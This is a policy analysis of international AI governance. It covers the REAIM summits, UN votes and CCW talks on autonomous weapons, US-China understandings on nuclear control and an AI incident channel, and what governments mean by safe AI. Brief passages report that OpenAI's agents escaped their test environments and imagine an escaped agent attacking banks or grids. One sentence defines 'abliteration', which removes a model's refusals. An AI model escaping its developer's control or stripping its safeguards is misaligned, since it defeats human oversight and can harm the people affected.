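The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which bring together governments, companies and researchers. The first, in The Hague in February 2023, produced a Call to Action that stressed responsible use in line with international law and invited governments to draw up national strategies. About 60 states endorsed it, including the United States and China. The organisers had not invited Russia.

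The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, went into more detail. Its Blueprint for Action said that humans remain responsible for the effects of military AI and should be appropriately involved in the use of force. It also called for human control over nuclear decisions and for efforts to stop AI from helping anyone acquire weapons of mass destruction. The United States and 60 other states endorsed it, but China, which sent a delegation, did not. The nuclear passage probably does not fully explain China's decision, because Xi accepted the same principle in a statement with President Joe Biden two months later.

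At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the Pathways to Action. This text affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and called for clear chains of command, risk assessments, testing and training. It also encouraged governments to share information, where national security allows, about how they supervise military AI. Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine endorsed it, but the United States and China did not.

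Support for the REAIM texts fell as they became more specific, but the American refusal also followed a change of government in Washington. The Biden administration had endorsed the Seoul text, which was already fairly detailed, even though China had declined to. Delegates in A Coruña told Reuters that strained relations between the United States and its European allies also made some countries hesitant to sign.

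### Votes in the General Assembly

The General Assembly has adopted non-binding resolutions on military AI in general and on autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without further human action.

The Netherlands and South Korea wrote the UN resolution on military AI and first proposed it in 2024, when only Russia and North Korea voted against it. The 2025 version called for informal exchanges in Geneva, which the Dutch delegate said would last three days. *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (UN Transcripts, 2025) records her promise of a "gradual step by step approach" with no fixed endpoint. Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, describe these UN discussions as a new forum for norms on military AI.

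The United States voted against the text on 1 December 2025, even though the talks would last only three days. Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia also voted against it (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 2025). China was not among these five opponents or the five states that abstained, so it almost certainly voted in favour.

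Votes on autonomous weapons go back further, to November 2023, when the General Assembly's disarmament committee first approved a resolution on them. The committee affirmed the urgent need to address the challenges these weapons pose and asked the Secretary-General to report on governments' views. The vote was 164 to 5, with 8 abstentions. China abstained, according to the United Nations, and *Large majority against killer robots* (2023) lists the United States among the supporters.

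By December 2025, when the full UN General Assembly adopted that year's version of the resolution, the United States had switched from support to opposition. The Assembly asked the parties to an existing weapons convention to finish drafting the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiations". The resolution passed by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the official record in the General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia also voted against it, and China abstained again.

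The rivalry does not easily explain the American reversal, since the two countries were already competing in 2023 and China voted the same way in 2023 and 2025. The US administration, however, had changed between the two votes, and the new one also opposed other disarmament texts on the day of the 2025 vote. Only the United States and Israel voted against a resolution on preventing an arms race in outer space, which 177 states supported.

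Most American allies did not follow. Support for the autonomous-weapons resolution in the disarmament committee dipped to 156 states in 2025, according to *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. It recovered the next year, judging by the title of the group's *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

A new UN resolution in December 2025, which demanded human control over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, divided governments differently. Nine voted against it, including Britain, France, Russia and the United States but not China. The three Western powers had already said in 2022 that humans would control their nuclear decisions, so they probably objected more to the UN making demands about their arsenals than to the principle.

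### What happened to the autonomous-weapons treaty

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Each of its protocols deals with one kind of weapon, such as blinding lasers. Its 128 parties include the United States, China and Russia, so a new protocol on autonomous weapons could bind the countries that matter most. But the parties decide by consensus, so any one party can block a proposal.

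Governments began discussing autonomous weapons under the convention in 2014. From 2023, an expert group had instructions to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). Diplomats use "instrument" for anything from a treaty to a voluntary code, so opponents of a treaty could stay in the talks. In September 2026 the group agreed on the elements. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries accepted a text defining the weapons, as a first step towards possible treaty talks.

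The convention's review conference in Geneva, from 16 to 21 November, had to decide what to do with this text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating rules. By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives a detailed account of how the proposal shrank, though Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty.

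| Stage | What governments would do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | Possibly only "consider and formulate" an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", with its legal force left open |
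| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" in the last hours. Løvold says that the United States and Russia had weakened the text together earlier in the week, but gives less detail about what the American delegation did. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes campaigners who also blamed both countries, and describes Russia as the main obstacle. These accounts do not blame China. China may not have needed to object because Russia was already doing so, in which case the conference did not test how far China would go.

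The parties now have until 2028 to draw up an instrument, a small advance on the old mandate, which covered only the elements of one. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it could also be seen as falling short. Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Russia, the United States and China can each still refuse to make the instrument binding.

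Russia and the United States, adversaries in most other matters, ended up on the same side because both want fewer limits on developing these weapons. The US-China rivalry gives Washington one motive for this, but it does not fully explain the outcome, because Russian objections alone would have blocked a treaty.

### What counts as an unacceptable weapon?

A Pentagon directive from January 2023 defines autonomous weapons broadly, as those that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive does not ban such weapons, but it requires them to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most new ones also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use.

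Washington has preferred an international agreement that restates existing law. In 2023 it joined Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, Poland and South Korea in proposing draft articles under the convention. These would rule out autonomous weapons that are designed to attack civilians, are certain to cause excessive civilian harm, or would act outside any commander's responsibility. Much of this would change little, because the laws of war already forbid attacks on civilians.

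China takes almost the opposite approach. It has said since 2018 that it supports banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defines them so narrowly that few weapons would qualify. In a 2022 working paper, it divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones and listed five characteristics of the unacceptable kind. A weapon must presumably have all five to be unacceptable, since the first, lethality, also applies to ordinary weapons such as rifles.

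This leaves out a lot, as a plausible example shows. Suppose an army launches a drone with an explosive charge towards an area ten kilometres wide to destroy tanks. The drone circles for up to an hour, recognises a tank by its shape and attacks without human approval. An operator can call it back by radio, and its software stays the same during the flight.

| Characteristic in the Chinese paper | Does the drone have it? |
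|---|---|
| Enough explosive power to kill | Yes |
| No human intervention or control during the whole task | Arguably not, since an operator sets the area and can intervene |
| No way to stop it once it has started | No, the operator can call it back |
| Kills regardless of conditions and targets | No, it looks for tanks |
| Learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond human expectations | No, the software does not change in flight |

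The drone is autonomous under the American definition but acceptable under the Chinese one. Even if its makers removed the radio link to protect it from jamming, it would still lack the last two characteristics. They could also improve the software with data from earlier flights, as long as engineers did this back at the base. Few armies would want a weapon that attacks anything and develops abilities its owners did not expect. China can therefore support a ban without giving up the autonomous weapons it is likely to build.

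Neither China nor the United States would prohibit this drone, though they disagree about what to call it. The United States would require that it pass the Pentagon's reviews and that its users follow the laws of war.

A broader rule could make a difference. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, recommended banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended limits on the kinds of target and on the area, duration and scale of use. Under these rules, the tank-hunting drone might remain legal if it covered a smaller area and flew for less time, but a version that hunted soldiers by body shape would be banned.

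The expert group's working drafts in 2024 and 2025 described an autonomous weapon in terms much closer to the American definition than to the Chinese one. This does not settle the dispute, because a broad definition only determines which weapons an agreement covers, and governments can still disagree about which of them to ban.

### Why smaller military powers sign, abstain or refuse

The Netherlands and South Korea want to use military AI but also want rules for it. Both have advanced armed forces and close ties to the United States. The Dutch government argues in *UNGA 1C80*, its statement to the disarmament committee, that AI can protect civilians and prevent wars in the right hands and do the opposite in the wrong ones. Non-binding principles suit both countries because they let a government keep buying AI while promising its public and its allies to use it carefully.

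Even these governments worry about restricting themselves. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, told the A Coruña summit that governments face a prisoner's dilemma because they want responsible limits but do not want to be bound by them while their adversaries are not. He pointed to the speed of both Russia and China. The Netherlands still signed, which was easier because the text imposed so few restrictions.

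Poland and Türkiye, both NATO members, abstained on the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons. Türkiye exports armed drones, and Poland is rearming next to Russia, so each could lose something if the talks led to strict rules. This is an inference from their circumstances, and a diplomat might give a different reason, such as not wanting to move the subject away from the convention in Geneva.

Other governments distrust the sponsors as well as the rules. Iran, which abstained on the military AI resolution, told the committee that a few countries must not monopolise new technologies and that "responsible" use was a vague and selective idea. Iran has lived under technology sanctions for decades and could reasonably fear that exporters would use such principles to refuse sales. Belarus complained that the text lacked clear definitions and duplicated the work of existing forums. Russia, which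 voted against the resolution, called "responsible use" an exclusively Western concept and said AI could reduce errors in combat.

Some of these objections are self-serving, but the complaint about definitions has merit. A government cannot easily tell what "human-centred" or "trustworthy" would require of a missile, so signing is riskier for a state that does not trust the drafters than for one that does.

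States' positions can also change. India voted against the first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, but in December 2025 it neither voted against nor abstained. The United States moved in the other direction over the same period. A state's view of these texts evidently depends on their wording and on who governs, as well as on its military interests.

### Could other governments go ahead without the two powers?

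Campaigners now want to move negotiations out of the convention. Løvold argues that governments serious about protecting people from these weapons will have to act elsewhere. They could negotiate through the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, or in a separate conference of willing governments. Either route would let the majority write real prohibitions without the agreement of Russia or the United States.

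Governments have bypassed the convention before. In the 1990s, those frustrated by its weak limits on landmines negotiated a separate treaty that banned anti-personnel mines completely. The United States, China and Russia never joined, but more than 160 countries did, and the United States hardly used such mines for three decades after the 1991 Gulf War. A treaty can restrain countries outside it by making a weapon disreputable, shrinking its market and complicating operations with allies who have banned it. It also gives members a common rule for purchases and exports, whatever the great powers do.

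The mine ban's recent setbacks support the opposing view. In November 2024 the Biden administration agreed to supply anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, which was a party to the treaty. In the winter of 2025–26, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left the treaty. All five border Russia, which had rejected the ban and used mines heavily in Ukraine, and they left when they felt threatened.

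A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably be harder to maintain than the one on mines. Armies had other ways to do much of what mines do, whereas autonomy may become useful in almost every kind of weapon. Public shame would also be less effective, because investigators can identify a mine from its fragments but may not be able to tell from a drone's wreckage whether a person approved the attack.

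The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is a more discouraging precedent. It had 74 parties by October 2025, none with nuclear weapons. A treaty on autonomous weapons would have the same weakness if most of its members did not make such weapons. It would be more effective if drone producers such as South Korea and Türkiye joined, but Türkiye has so far abstained even on a request to prepare for negotiations.

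## What have Washington and Beijing agreed with each other on AI?

The United States and China have signed no agreement with each other on AI. They have reached several understandings, mainly on human control of nuclear weapons and on warning each other about AI incidents, and each government has published its own account of them. Where the accounts match, both governments have publicly accepted the same idea. Some of the boldest claims come from only one side, or from an official speaking on television.

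| Date and place | Understanding on AI | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024, Geneva | First government talks on AI, with no agreed result | Separate official statements |
| November 2024, Lima | Humans keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Matching official readouts |
| October 2025, Busan | General intention to cooperate on AI | Statements by both sides |
| May 2026, Beijing | Government talks on AI to resume | Chinese ministry statement; American remarks to the press |
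| September 2026, Washington | A regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Nearly identical official lists |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | Humans involved in military decisions that use AI | An American minister's remarks to the press |

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. The first round took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and produced no joint statement. The delegations discussed technical risks, global governance and each side's other concerns, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American restrictions on technology.

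The main result of the Biden period came that November in Lima, where Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their official summaries of the meeting.

The commitment covers the decision to launch, but not the systems that inform it, such as the satellites and radars that detect an attack and the software that interprets their data. In 1983 a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight reflected off clouds for American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. An AI system could make a more convincing mistake. A president with only minutes to respond would still make the decision, but would base it on the system's output.

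Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. Sun, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, proposes that the two sides instead break the systems down into steps and look for the risks in each. That would require some openness about nuclear forces, which he does not expect soon.

Neither country can check whether the other is following the principle, but each has its own strong reason to follow it, since no leader wants software to start a nuclear war. This probably made the principle easy to accept.

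Unofficial experts may have helped. Those in the Brookings-Tsinghua talks had been discussing AI and security since 2019, well before the presidents took up the nuclear question, though the timing does not prove that they had any influence. Sun wants the next such meetings to work out which other strategic weapons the principle should cover, so that officials would have a definition to start from.

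### Beijing, May 2026

The two governments let the Geneva talks lapse after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and the second round never took place. When Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, that October, both sides said they would pursue mutually beneficial cooperation on AI, but they did not restart the talks.

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On the flight home, he told reporters that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails". Four days later, China's foreign ministry said that the presidents had "agreed to launch government-to-government dialogue on AI".

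Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has become the main American negotiator on AI, told CNBC during the visit that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to make sure "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". Focusing on terrorists and criminals suits both governments, because neither has to discuss how its own military or intelligence services use AI. But the aim is hard to reconcile with China's open-weight models, which criminals can download.

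Four months later, Stan (2026) pointed out in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the governments had signed nothing in Beijing. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, had found in *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) that the strategic competition was unchanged. It predicted that further meetings would manage tensions and limit risks without resolving the main conflicts, and the September summit largely matched that prediction.

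### Washington, September 2026

American officials sent mixed signals before Xi's visit. Early in September, Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). A week later, he said he was open to discussing "shared risks" with China (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*).

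On 20 September Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan and proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he kept chip export controls out of the proposal. Beijing had not answered by the next day, but by the end of the week both governments had announced an agreement.

Announcements by Washington and Beijing are the best evidence of any bilateral understanding on AI since the Lima meeting. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a news report on ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both governments.

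| Point | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | "Risks and benefits related to SI" | "Risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

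*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". But *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings*, from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), uses "AI" throughout. China seems to have accepted the term in the American text without adopting it. The difference in wording does no harm here, since both governments mean the same technology, but it shows that they may describe even an announced agreement differently.

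The presidents still disagreed about restricting AI. Xi called for safeguards and human control at the White House, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A dialogue and a warning channel suited both positions because they don't limit what companies may build.

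The two militaries separately agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". If an autonomous drone hit a ship, for example, communication between the militaries might matter more than the AI channel. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthrough at the summit, though analysts told the network that the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

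### What the AI safety channel is for

The channel is meant to stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack. If an AI agent running on American servers escaped its developer's control and broke into a Chinese bank, Chinese investigators would trace the break-in to the United States and might suspect American intelligence. American officials could use the channel to quickly explain what had happened and help the bank block the agent. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 shows that such a case is realistic.

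Bessent described the plan in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), either country could promptly warn the other of serious incidents involving its models. In the wider dialogue, the two countries would compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgment in command. He also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

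Most practical details are still missing. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

| Question | Public answer by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Which incidents does it cover? | "Serious" ones involving a country's own models, with no stated threshold |
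| Who staffs it? | Not announced; Bessent and He's teams handled the September talks |
| What must a warning contain? | Not announced |
| Has either side used it? | No known use |
| Has the wider dialogue met? | It was due in November; no session apart from the presidents' meeting is publicly known |

*U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) described the original proposal as covering incidents that threaten national security. A model that robs thousands of pensioners might be a serious incident without meeting that threshold. Without an agreed list of reportable incidents, officials will probably report too little, because each warning reveals a weakness to a rival.

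Governments also depend on what companies tell them. If a model escaped, its developer would have to notice and inform its own government, which would then have to decide whether to inform the other. Warnings are even harder with open-weight models. If a gang in a third country uses a Chinese model for a cyberattack, Beijing may not know, and it is unclear whether China would be responsible for giving a warning.

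Some commentators compare the channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. That line connected the leaders who would decide whether to fight. An AI channel would also need engineers who can read technical logs and act within minutes. It would work only if both sides answered calls. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

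Experts interviewed for *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) see the best prospects for cooperation in shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity and in agreed procedures for a crisis. This seems a sensible place to start. Both countries' banks and power grids run on much of the same software, so a country that warns the other about a flaw could also protect itself.

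### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen during the summit of APEC, a forum of 21 Pacific Rim economies. China's official account is a readout from the state news agency Xinhua, which Guangming Online published as *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026). The main American account of the AI discussion is what Bessent told CNBC the next day, covered in a Reuters report that AsiaOne published as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

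| Subject | American account | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| "Minimum guardrails" | Bessent's reported remarks mention human involvement and other safeguards, but not this phrase | Not mentioned |
| Military decisions | Bessent says both presidents agreed that humans should always be involved | Not mentioned |
| Human control in general | Implied by the military point | Xi says both countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control" |
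| Cooperation on AI | Bessent says competition will not affect the military understanding | Xi wants coordination against security risks; Trump wants more cooperation on "super intelligence" |
| Global rules | Trump warns that regulation could hold back innovation | Not mentioned |
| Chip restrictions | Bessent defends them | Not mentioned |

BigGo Finance, a news aggregator, reports in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) that the presidents agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for managing AI safety. It also reports that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with great interest but without going into a definition. Neither Xinhua nor Bessent confirms the phrase "minimum guardrails", so it is not good evidence of a new agreement. It may be a loose description of the dialogue and channel agreed in September.

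The military understanding has better support, because a minister who attended the trip described it in detail. But Bessent described it in different ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human.

These versions would have very different effects. A rule for every military decision might forbid a drone from choosing which tank to hit. A rule for major operations would allow it, as long as a general had ordered the attack. "Involved" is also vague, since it could mean approving each strike or only switching the system on. The weaker version would require almost nothing of either army, as neither is likely to let software start a war by itself.

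Xinhua's silence does not show that Bessent was wrong, because Xi's general call for human control is consistent with what Bessent described and China had accepted the nuclear principle two years before. But China has not publicly accepted a rule covering conventional weapons, so it is too early to count one as agreed. Campaigners say American diplomats in Geneva were helping to weaken a proposed treaty on autonomous weapons in the same week.

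Trump was clearer about global rules. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that he warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi asked for cooperation on safety. Trump's warning is consistent with his talks with Xi, because a bilateral understanding leaves him free to decide how to apply it, whereas many governments would have a say in a global rule.

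APEC's own work on AI avoids this dispute. The leaders ended their meeting with a text called the Shenzhen Outlook, according to China Briefing's *Shenzhen APEC 2026* (2026). A year earlier in South Korea, they had adopted a voluntary AI Initiative for 2026 to 2030, which encourages innovation, training and investment in infrastructure. APEC works by consensus, so the United States and China both had to accept it. Xi raised similar themes on 18 November, when he urged Asia-Pacific economies to coordinate more on AI and the digital economy, according to Stan's *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (2026).

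### Talking about safety while restricting chips

Ten governments signed the American-led San Francisco Declaration on Sunday 15 November, and the Commerce Department announced tighter limits on remote access to advanced chips the next day. Xi still met Trump three days later and greeted him at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since 2012, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

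Keeping chips out of the safety talks has probably helped the talks survive. If a warning channel depended on chip sales, every new restriction on those sales would put it at risk. Even so, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) counts chip restrictions among the main threats to the détente, along with an unfinished tariff deal and political change in Washington.

Chinese analysts do not accept that chips are a separate subject. Fudan University calls them the most easily verified test of both sides' sincerity. Around the time of the Beijing summit, the Commerce Department reportedly approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to about ten Chinese companies, up to 75,000 each. But the chips had to pass through the United States for testing, and part of the revenue had to go to the US government. Beijing feared tampering and did not want to depend on such terms. In November Bessent said there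 had been a "paucity of orders".

Bessent has also said that the United States can talk to China about AI because "we are in the lead". That argument makes the talks easier to defend in Washington but may limit what they can achieve. China has little reason to accept strict limits on advanced models if it thinks their purpose is to keep it behind, and Washington will not slow its own companies if it thinks that would let China catch up. Warnings and exchanges on testing avoid this problem because they require neither side to slow down.

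The choice of Bessent has similarly mixed effects. As Treasury secretary, he also leads the trade talks, so AI gets regular attention from someone with access to the president. But if the trade truce collapses, the AI talks could lose both their negotiators and the goodwill behind them.

### Could a two-power deal lead to wider rules?

The practical argument for starting with the United States and China is that their companies build almost all of the most capable models, so a safety test that both governments accept would cover most of them. An agreed definition of a serious incident could also be useful elsewhere, such as in the common incident reports that Costa Rica has proposed at the UN.

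Sun wants to widen the nuclear principle first, by bringing in Britain, France and Russia and then taking it to the UN. Britain and France already made the same commitment with the United States in 2022, so Russia is the only one of the five recognised nuclear powers that has not made it. Vladimir Putin was also in Shenzhen, and Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026) reports that the three leaders reached agreements on nuclear risks. They could take up the principle in the same setting.

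Climate policy also offers an encouraging precedent. In November 2014 the United States and China announced their climate targets together, which helped prepare the Paris Agreement a year later. But governments were already negotiating a climate treaty at the UN and could take up what the two had agreed there. On AI, the Trump administration opposes global rules and voted against even a scientific panel. Other governments could still copy a US-China standard, but they would have no negotiation in which to change it.

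In an interview that Reuters reported around the time of the Beijing summit, Bessent said that the United States would put "U.S. best practices and U.S. values" into AI models and "roll those out to the world". Other countries would receive the result without having helped to write it, which is the main reason to fear that a two-power deal would replace wider cooperation. Sun denies that China wants a "G2", meaning joint rule by the two powers, and presents their cooperation as a responsibility that comes with their capabilities. But whatever the two governments call their arrangement, a country whose hospitals use an American or Chinese model has little say in how the developer tested it.

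The incident channel has the same weakness. If an escaped American model attacked a power grid in Kenya, the arrangement would not require the United States to warn anyone there. The dialogue's topics also reflect the two powers' own worries. Developing countries at the UN have asked above all for access to computing power and skills, which are not among the dialogue's announced aims.

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how a deal between two powers can win wide support and still treat countries unequally. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the treaty in Geneva. Other governments then won changes, including a promise by the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament, and nearly every country eventually joined. But the treaty still allows only some states to have nuclear weapons, and India has refused to sign it for that reason.

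So far, Washington and Beijing have agreed too little on AI to impose much on anyone. Before that changes, other governments could reasonably ask them to publish any incident definitions and testing methods they agree on, and to give third countries a way to receive warnings. Neither request would require the United States to accept a global regulator, and a refusal would be a sign that the two powers mean to keep the arrangement to themselves.

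## What do governments mean by safer and more predictable AI?

Diplomats use "safe" and "predictable" for at least six different aims, and a measure that serves one can harm another. For example, Xi Jinping asked in Shenzhen for human control of AI. Four days earlier, ten governments in San Francisco were concerned about depending on a hostile supplier.

### Three meanings of "safe"

Engineers consider a system safe if it does its job without serious failures and stays under human control. A hospital model that invents a drug dose is unsafe in this sense. OpenAI's agents were also unsafe when they escaped their test environments in July 2026.

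Misuse is a separate problem, because a model can work correctly and still help someone do harm, for example by explaining how to grow a dangerous virus. According to the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), governments and companies that met in Paris on 9 November 2026 wanted to reduce both "dangerous misuse", for example in cyberattacks or biological weapons, and the separate risks of growing autonomy and "loss of control". Nine governments signed, including Britain, Canada, France and Japan, along with nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The United States and China did not sign.

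A government may also call AI safe when no foreign power can use it to spy on or pressure the country, or cut off the supply. Safety in this sense depends more on who controls a product than on how well it works. The founding members of Pax Silica had this meaning in mind when they wrote of protecting technology and infrastructure from "undue access, influence, or control", in the text that Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published.

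China has its own version of this third meaning. In a position paper for a UN meeting on information security in July 2026, China argued that countries should respect each other's "digital sovereignty" and choose their own path in technology, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026). Digital sovereignty means a state's claimed right, or practical ability, to control the technology and data used on its territory.

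Europeans also use the term "digital sovereignty", but ChinaTechNews points out that they mostly mean control over their own infrastructure and data, not a right to non-interference by other governments. A European official who uses the term may want to rent servers from a European company, while a Chinese official may want foreign governments to stop commenting on how China regulates its internet.

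Open-weight models show how these aims can conflict. A ministry that has downloaded a model can keep using it if a foreign supplier cuts off access. But criminals can remove the same model's safeguards, for example by "abliteration", which means editing its weights so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. The developers who signed in Paris acknowledged this risk and also wanted to preserve the benefits of open weights. Two of them, Mistral AI and Hugging Face, depend on open-weight models for much of their business.

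Translation adds to the confusion. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, as does the Russian *bezopasnost*. China's Global AI Governance Initiative, reproduced in UNCTAD's *Contribution by China to the CSTD 2025-2026 priority theme* (2025), uses *anquan* twice in one sentence. The first use refers to a cooperative approach to security among states, and the second to the principle of giving development and *anquan* equal weight. The second use could cover faulty software, foreign spies or both, but an English translator has to choose one word for it.

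### Three meanings of "predictable"

For a customer, predictability means next year's chips will arrive and the model behind a product will still be available. For a developer or investor, it means the rules will not suddenly change. For a military planner, it means a rival is unlikely to mistake an accident for an attack. The planned US-China incident channel is meant to provide this last kind of predictability.

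Governments can cause uncertainty by removing rules as well as by adding them, so light rules are not always stable. When the Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, companies that had prepared for it had wasted their effort. In June 2026, 35 governments promised to champion a "pro-growth regulatory environment", according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. That wording suggests light rules, which may not be predictable ones.

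The Paris signatories asked for something closer to stability, a "clear, understandable, and predictable regulatory framework". Japan signed both texts within five months, and it can keep both promises if its rules are light, clear and slow to change. If a dangerous new model makes stricter rules necessary, Japanese officials will have to decide which promise to put first.

### Comparing the texts

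The table matches a phrase from each text with the meaning it fits best. The last column lists aims that the signatories left out or barely mentioned.

| Text | Phrase or aim | Closest meaning | Missing or barely present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration, December 2025 | "undue access, influence, or control" | Protecting the state | Human control of AI; criminal misuse; crises between rivals |
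| Joint Statement on AI Opportunity, June 2026 | "pro-growth regulatory environment" | Regulation, though light more than stable | Human control of AI; misuse; crises between rivals |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | Keeping access to critical technologies | Steady access and protecting the state | Human control of AI; crises between rivals |
| WAICO agreement, July 2026 | "beneficial, safe and fair direction" | Unclear; it could be any of the three meanings of "safe" | Specific kinds of misuse; crises between rivals |
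| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | "secure, trustworthy and robust" | Systems that do not fail, and some protection from attack | Loss of human control; crises between rivals |
| UN resolution, March 2024 | "improper or malicious" design or use | Preventing both failure and misuse | Protecting the state; crises between rivals |
| Shanghai Cooperation Organization, September 2025 | "safety, controllability, reliability" | Systems that do not fail, and possibly protecting the state | Specific kinds of misuse; crises between rivals |

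None of these texts deals with the danger that rivals misread each other, mainly because most of them cover trade or civilian AI. Governments have left the problem to military declarations and US-China talks, so most countries have no part in solving it.

The Pax Silica members prefer "trusted" to "safe". "Trust", "trusted" and "trustworthy" appear five times in the founding declaration and six times in the June statement, while "safe" appears in neither. "Trusted" mostly describes partners, networks and suppliers. A thoroughly tested Chinese model could therefore count as untrusted, even though a model from a trusted supplier can still make up a drug dose. Science and Technology Daily complained that the San Francisco signatories were building an exclusive circle "in the name of security". The complaint is partisan, but it is right that the security in the text is mostly about which partners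 and suppliers to rely on.

The San Francisco document also addresses steady supply. According to Times of Oman, the signatories argued that diversified and trusted supply chains would help countries keep access to critical technologies. They wanted access to new technology to benefit all sides, and they recognised the need to address economic coercion. A customer could welcome all of this, but the signatories also called for stricter enforcement of national controls on sensitive technology, and those controls can cut off a customer's access.

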